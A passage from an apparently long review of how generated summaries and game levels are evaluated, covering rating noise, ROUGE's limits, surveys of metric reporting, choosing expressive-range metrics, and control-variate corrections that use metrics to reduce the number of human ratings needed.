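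| Collector | 7.8 | 11.3 | 23.2 |

Each agent had the most events on its own levels, which is what the search had rewarded. But the other two agents both had the fewest events on the Collector's levels, so no single ranking of the three groups of levels by event count fits all three agents. Averaging over the agents would hide this difference, because the Killer's and Collector's levels would each average about 14.1 events.

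Zhang and colleagues assume that more events mean more engagement, and they leave tests with people to future work. In *Adapting Procedural Content Generation to Player Personas Through Evolution* (2021), Fernandes, Jørgensen and Poldervaart also found that levels evolved for one of four rule-based agents suited that agent specifically, but real players are less single-minded than these agents. *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans* (2022) derives player types from recordings of human play instead of inventing them, and also models players' emotional responses, which should make simulated players more realistic for testing levels.

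The order of play also makes ratings differ. A player learns from each level and may tire of the game, so the same level can feel easier or duller when played fourth than when played first. A practice level, as in the 37-player Mario study, should reduce the effect of early learning. Randomising the order prevents it from favouring one generator, but order effects still add noise to every rating.

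### Ratings or rankings

People also use rating scales differently. Suppose one player rates three levels 7, 6 and 5, and another rates them 3, 2 and 1. They agree on the order, but a level that only the first player tried will look much better than one that only the second tried. The collection of short Mario levels had fewer than two ratings per level on average, so this noise could have lowered the correlations of every metric that Summerville and colleagues tested.

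Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), in *Ratings are overrated!*, argue that ratings are fundamentally flawed. The main alternative they consider is asking people to rank two or more experiences, which was still rare in user research at the time. Ranking removes differences in how generously people mark, and it doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 6 to 7.

For the 2019 summariser, Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to mark outputs from 1 to 10. But good labellers used the scale differently from one another, many marks bunched at values such as 7 and 8, and the marks drifted as the model's output changed, so the team switched to asking labellers to choose between outputs.

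Hosking and colleagues, however, chose ratings because an earlier study, RankME, found that people agreed most when they saw several outputs together and gave each an absolute mark. Seeing the outputs together may affect agreement more than whether people give marks or ranks. This is difficult to arrange for games, since players have to remember one level while they play the next.

### Telling noise from taste

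Researchers can tell guesses from firm preferences by asking the same people the same question twice, because people are more likely to change their answer if they were guessing.

Suppose a rating is the sum of a quality everyone recognises, personal taste and random noise. The correlation between two people's ratings then gives the share of the variation that comes from the common quality. The correlation between one person's two ratings of the same levels gives the share from quality and taste together. For enjoyment of the short Mario levels, these correlations were 0.45 and 0.64, which would make the variation 45% common quality, 19% personal taste and 36% noise. This is a rough illustration, because the 0.64 comes from one volunteer who rated 38 levels twice.

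More ratings from the same person would remove that person's noise and leave the taste. More people would remove both and leave the common quality, which is useful for choosing one level for everybody. But even a metric that measured the common quality perfectly would have a limited correlation with one person's lasting preferences:

√(0.45 ÷ 0.64) = 0.84

The limit is lower if players split into two groups with opposite tastes. If half of them rate a level at 7 and half rate it at 1, its average is 4, the same as a level that everyone rates at 4. A designer would need separate scores for the two groups to see the difference.

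### Failures that noise can't explain

Noise in human ratings may explain some of the worst results for metrics, such as the correlations of at most 0.08 that Kryściński and colleagues found between ROUGE and ratings of single summaries. If the true correlation were 0.3, a rating reliability of about 0.07 would lower it to 0.08, even with a perfectly reliable metric. Judging by SummEval, online workers' ratings may well be that unreliable, so the result is weak evidence about ROUGE.

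Leniency might also track difficulty better than its correlation of 0.199 in the 37-player study suggests. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.199 if the ratings had a reliability of about 0.16. That would be very low for difficulty ratings in general, but it is possible for levels of such similar difficulty.

Correcting for rater error leaves most of the evidence against ROUGE in place. In the 2020 experiment, ROUGE agreed with a rater on 57.7% of pairs from the smaller supervised model, while raters agreed with each other on 68.6%. If raters make independent errors at the same rate on every pair, these figures imply that ROUGE picks the better summary about 63% of the time. The correction makes no difference for the human-feedback model's summaries, where ROUGE was at chance.

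The fact-checking scores of Liu and colleagues are a stricter test because they are much more reliable and are based on the question that suits ROUGE best. On individual news summaries, ROUGE-1 still had a τ of only 0.47, which corresponds to about 73% agreement. The scores have an alpha of 0.76, and averaging three workers per summary gives a reliability of about 0.9, so correcting for noise would raise a correlation by only about 5%. ROUGE-1 correctly ordered six of the 11 pairs of news systems with the closest human scores, which is no better than guessing, although the human order is also least certain for these pairs.

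Random errors in the ratings also can't account for the fall in readability that Paulus and his co-authors found after training on ROUGE alone. Such errors would make a real difference harder to detect, but they would hardly create one of that size across 100 articles. More careful ratings also wouldn't change the fact that ROUGE-1 ignores word order.

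## How published research uses these metrics and how to combine them with human ratings

Many published papers include no human ratings, which are noisy but are still the most direct evidence of what people think of a summary or a level.

### What papers on generated text report

Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) read 110 papers from two 2023 conferences for *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*. Of these, 102 evaluated a text generator, and summarisation was the most common task. They counted 98 papers with automatic metrics, 59 with human evaluation and 53 with both, so 45 papers, or about 44%, used metrics alone. These counts imply 104 papers instead of 102, so one must be slightly off. They also cite an earlier survey by van der Lee and others, in which almost half the papers used only automatic metrics.

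Two surveys from 2026 cover far more papers, because language models did most of the reading. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using language-model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

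Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, looked at papers on generating longer texts and left out translation. Adding up their counts for each year gives:

| Year | Papers on longer texts | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled in two years, but the number without it quadrupled. The true shares with human evaluation are probably a little higher, because the language models missed it in 3 of 50 rejected papers that the researchers checked. That error is too small to explain a fall of more than 20 percentage points in one year.

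The evidence that language-model judges are replacing human evaluation is mixed. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers using such a judge were 28% more likely to include human evaluation than papers without one. Perhaps researchers who evaluate carefully use both.

A bigger problem is that only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge compared its scores with people's. Another 179 had both kinds of score but didn't compare them. In about three quarters of those 179, people and the judge had assessed at least one of the same qualities, so the comparison would have taken very little extra work.

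Papers also rarely explain their choice of metric. Schmidtová and colleagues counted 634 uses of 283 differently named metrics and found no stated reason for 77% of the uses. For another 10%, the only reason given was that earlier papers had used the same metric. Papers justified just five uses by arguing that the metric correlates with human judgement. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that the papers stated which quality a metric was supposed to measure in at most 36% of mentions.

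Researchers often treat a score as evidence of overall quality. The typical gain in ROUGE is too small to show that people would prefer the new summaries, though readers of a paper that reports one may conclude that they would. Large gains can also mislead. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) cites a 2008 analysis by Conroy and Dang of summarisers tuned for ROUGE during the DUC evaluations. The summarisers' ROUGE scores became indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but their human ratings hardly improved.

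### Scores that depend on the software

A ROUGE score also depends on the program that computes it and on settings such as stemming. Stemming raises the ROUGE-1 score of Lin's example sentence "police kill the gunman" from 3/4 to 4/4. It changes the average over a whole test set much less, but new systems typically win by only half a point.

Most papers don't give enough detail for readers to check their scores. Schmidtová and colleagues found no details of the software in about 63% of the papers that used ROUGE, and in slightly more of those that used BLEU. They cite *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023), which deals with published ROUGE scores that came from faulty software or can't be reproduced. This matters most when researchers copy a rival's score from an earlier paper and compute their own with a different program, because part of the gap may then come from the software. Papers could name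 the package, its version and its settings in one line. Publishing the summaries would help even more, since other researchers could then score all the systems with the same program.

Researchers have not agreed on which variant of ROUGE to report. Oliva and colleagues describe a 2013 study of news summaries in which ROUGE-1 tracked human judgement worst and ROUGE-4 best, and a 2017 study on other data in which ROUGE-1 did best.

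Human evaluations are no easier to repeat. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details that a paper should report about its raters and their task, and expected most studies to need 15 or 16 of them. Only about half the papers included the raters' guidelines or justified their choice of qualities. Hardly any calculated in advance how many ratings they would need.

### How researchers evaluate level generators

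*On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* is the best survey of level generators. It covers 86 papers from roughly 2018 to 2023, each presenting a new generator. Human players took part in the evaluation in 27 of the papers, which leaves 59 (69%) without player evaluation. The survey doesn't report how many papers relied on metrics alone. Some of the 59 may have asked people to design levels with the generator, which the survey counts separately, and a few may have had no evaluation at all.

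Thirty-three papers evaluated their levels with a fitness score. According to the survey, such scores give a partial view at best and can be misleading. A high score is also expected when the generator searched for levels that score well.

Most comparisons in these papers were also between versions of the same generator, with and without its main algorithm or with different settings or algorithms. Beating a version that makes random choices shows that the algorithm has an effect, but not that the generator improves on existing ones. Only 11 papers compared their generator with a system from earlier research. One reason is that 47 papers used their own game or level format, and earlier generators couldn't produce levels for it without extra work.

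The survey suggests that some researchers include numbers only because reviewers expect a results section. It recommends that conferences also accept papers that describe a new generator and show its levels without measuring anything. That would remove some meaningless numbers, but readers would then depend on examples the generator's makers had picked. Printing randomly chosen levels, as Summerville and Mateas did, would at least stop the makers from showing only the best ones.

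The survey also recommends reusing games, code and questionnaires. Eight papers used a questionnaire that earlier research had validated, and more than twice as many wrote their own questions. If every study asks about enjoyment in different words, readers can't tell whether players liked one generator's levels more than another's.

### What cheap metrics do well

The metrics are still useful. A developer who changes a program every day can use them to score thousands of outputs after each change, which no panel of raters could do. The same metric software with the same settings will also give those outputs the same scores next year, while a new panel might score them differently.

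Metrics can also point to bad output. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) tested 21 metrics and found that they reflected human judgement only weakly, but that they could help developers find the cases where a system performs poorly. Data from Chaganty and colleagues show how far this goes. They had people check 1,455 answers that programs had written to search-engine questions, and compared the verdicts with ROUGE-L:

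| ROUGE-L | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 285 | 19 |
| Below 0.5 | 815 | 336 |

Of the answers that scored above 0.5, 94% were correct. Of the wrong answers, 95% scored below 0.5, so a developer looking for mistakes should start with the low-scoring answers. But 71% of the low-scoring answers were also correct, and most of these scored low because they used different words from the reference. A person should therefore check a low-scoring answer before rejecting it. An answer with a perfect score can also be wrong. When asked how far into a pregnancy a woman can feel the baby move, two programs answered "37 to 41 weeks", which exactly matched an incorrect reference.

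The strongest case for using metrics on levels is to measure variety. A typical chart by Smith and Whitehead covers 10,000 levels. Playing them all would take about 56 hours, even at 20 seconds a level, and nobody could remember them well enough to judge how varied they were.

### Choosing which metrics to plot

Researchers often use expressive range charts to argue that one generator is more varied than another because its levels cover more of the chart. That conclusion depends on which two metrics are on the axes, but *The Right Variety* (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023) reports that most papers simply reuse linearity and leniency or plot every possible pair. The definition of linearity also varies, and in one dungeon generator it is based on the number of paths between doors.

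Withington and Tokarchuk propose three criteria for choosing a pair:

- **Fitness independence:** Good levels should be spread evenly over the chart. Suppose one axis is the width of the widest gap, and Mario can't jump the gaps in the right half of the chart. A generator that fills the right half looks more varied, but only because it makes levels that nobody can finish.
- **Mutual independence:** The two metrics should correlate as little as possible. In levels of equal length, the number of enemies and the number of enemies per column always rise together, so every level falls on one diagonal line and the rest of the chart stays empty whatever the generator does.
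- **Minimal alternative metric independence:** The pair should account for as much as possible of the variation in the metrics that are not on the chart. Otherwise, levels can be widely spread on the chart and still be nearly identical in some other respect, such as the items they contain.

Researchers apply the criteria by computing all the candidate metrics for a large set of levels, measuring how well each pair of metrics meets each criterion, and ranking the pairs. A set of n metrics has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 18 metrics give 153. Withington and Tokarchuk tried this on more than 150 pairs, using 9,015 Mario levels from nine generators and the original game. They used Robin Baumgarten's A* agent to test whether each level could be finished.

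The criteria are a clear improvement on choosing metrics by habit, but they don't involve players. A pair of metrics could rank highly because it captures differences in tile counts that nobody notices during play. Conversely, Withington and Tokarchuk point out that two metrics that both track human judgement may still make an uninformative chart. The best metrics for describing variety may also be poor for judging quality. If fitness means how much players enjoy a level, for example, a metric that predicts enjoyment well fails the first criterion, because the good levels all lie at one end of its axis.

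### Correcting a small sample of ratings

A metric can also help researchers get a more accurate estimate from a limited number of human ratings. Suppose researchers want to know the average rating people would give to 1,000 summaries written by a summariser, but can collect only 100 ratings. They could have people rate 100 summaries chosen at random and take the average. Over many such samples, the estimates would be correct on average, but any one sample may happen to contain unusually good summaries.

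ROUGE can help to detect such a lucky sample, because it costs nothing to compute for all 1,000 summaries. If the 100 rated summaries have a higher average ROUGE score than the full set, they are probably a little better than the full set too, and the researchers should lower their estimate. Chaganty and colleagues do this with control variates, a standard method in statistics:

estimate = average rating − b × (average score of the rated outputs − average score of all outputs)

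Here b is the average change in human rating associated with a one-point increase in the metric. In an invented example, the rated summaries average 4.6 out of 7 in human ratings and 34 on ROUGE, while the full set averages 32 on ROUGE. If b is 0.05, the corrected estimate of the full set's average rating is 4.6 − 0.05 × (34 − 32) = 4.5.

The correction adds no systematic error however bad the metric is, though a poor metric saves no money on human ratings. A metric that overrates padded summaries raises both averages in the brackets, and their difference is zero in the long run because the sample is random. Estimating b from the same ratings does add a small bias, but it soon becomes negligible as the number of ratings grows.

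### Why the saving depends on the squared correlation

How much a metric saves follows from the variance of the estimate. Let V be the variance of true quality between outputs, where true quality means the average of infinitely many people's ratings. Let R be the variance that comes from raters disagreeing about the same output, and ρ the correlation between the metric and true quality. Scale the metric so that its variance is 1. With one rating per output and the metric's average over all outputs known, each rated output contributes

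variance = V + R + b² − 2 × b × ρ × √V

This is smallest when b = ρ × √V. Then b² equals ρ² × V and the last term equals −2 × ρ² × V, which leaves

variance = V × (1 − ρ²) + R

The saving depends on the square of the correlation, because the correlation reflects how closely the metric follows quality and also limits how large a correction is safe to make. If raters never disagreed, R would be zero, and a metric with a correlation of 0.3 would remove 9% of the variance, while one with a correlation of 0.8 would remove 64%. In that case, halving the number of ratings would require a correlation of about 0.71.

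Real raters do disagree, and the metric can't remove their noise. The share of the variance that it removes is

saving = ρ² × V ÷ (V + R)

If R is as large as V, the savings at correlations of 0.3 and 0.8 fall to 4.5% and 32%. Even a perfect metric would then only halve the number of ratings needed.

Researchers who have correlated a metric with individual people's ratings can square that correlation to estimate the share of ratings the metric would save, because the correlation already reflects the noise in those ratings. For the short Notch levels, the number of enemies correlated with difficulty ratings at 0.72, so about 48 ratings plus the enemy counts should estimate the generator's average difficulty as precisely as 100 ratings alone. For enjoyment, where the correlation was 0.42, it would take about 82 ratings.

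These figures are rough and apply only to correlations across individual outputs of one generator. A high system-level correlation, such as ROUGE's 0.98 on the 2002 DUC data, doesn't help here because the estimate is of a single system's average.

### What the method saved in practice

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method with 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions. The method reduced the number of judgements needed by 7% to 13%, so researchers would still have to pay for at least 87 of every 100. To find out why the saving was so small, they repeated the calculation with noiseless ratings and then with a perfect metric:

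| Metric | Raters | Judgements saved |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Existing | 7% to 13% |
| Existing | Without noise | 30% to 41% |
| Perfect | Existing | 58% to 86% |

The top figure of 86% is probably too high. The researchers used the average of the two or three ratings of each output as their perfect metric, so it contained some of the same errors as the ratings it was supposed to predict.

They also proved that, without further assumptions, no other unbiased method using the same ratings and metric has a lower worst-case variance. Better statistical methods alone therefore can't make up for a weak metric, so the remaining options are to improve the metric or to ask a question that people answer more consistently.

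Chaganty and colleagues tried the second option by asking people to correct a summary and measuring how much they changed. R was as large as V when people rated overall quality from 1 to 3, but only 0.36 times as large with corrections. Corrections therefore cut the total variance of one judgement by about a third (from 2V to 1.36V), but raised its price by more than 150%, from $0.15 to about $0.40 per summary. If precision were the only aim, buying more of the cheaper ratings would have given more of it for the same money. But corrections also show developers what was wrong with the summary.

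Language-model judges could make the method more worthwhile, because many of them correlate better with people on single outputs than ROUGE does. The benefit depends on which quality is being rated, though. Yang and colleagues found median correlations near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence across published comparisons of judges with people, and a correlation of 0.4 reduces the number of human ratings needed by at most 16%.

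A later method, prediction-powered inference, uses essentially the same correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced it in 2023 for any setting with a few human labels and many machine predictions. It takes the average prediction over all outputs and adds the average of rating minus prediction in the rated sample. This sets b to 1, which suits a judge that predicts ratings on the scale people use. If the predictions are poor, a b of 1 can make the estimate less precise than one based on the ratings alone, so a later version chooses b from the data. The method also provides confidence intervals and works for quantities other than averages, such as medians.

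Both methods need human ratings of a random sample of outputs from the system under test. Ratings of last year's summariser can't correct the scores of this year's, especially if developers have since trained it to score well on the metric. The correction still works if they collect new ratings after the training. If training raised ROUGE but made the summaries less readable, as happened in the experiment by Paulus and his co-authors, the new ratings would lower the estimate to match people's judgement of the new summaries. The only drawback would be that the methods save fewer ratings if ROUGE had stopped tracking quality.
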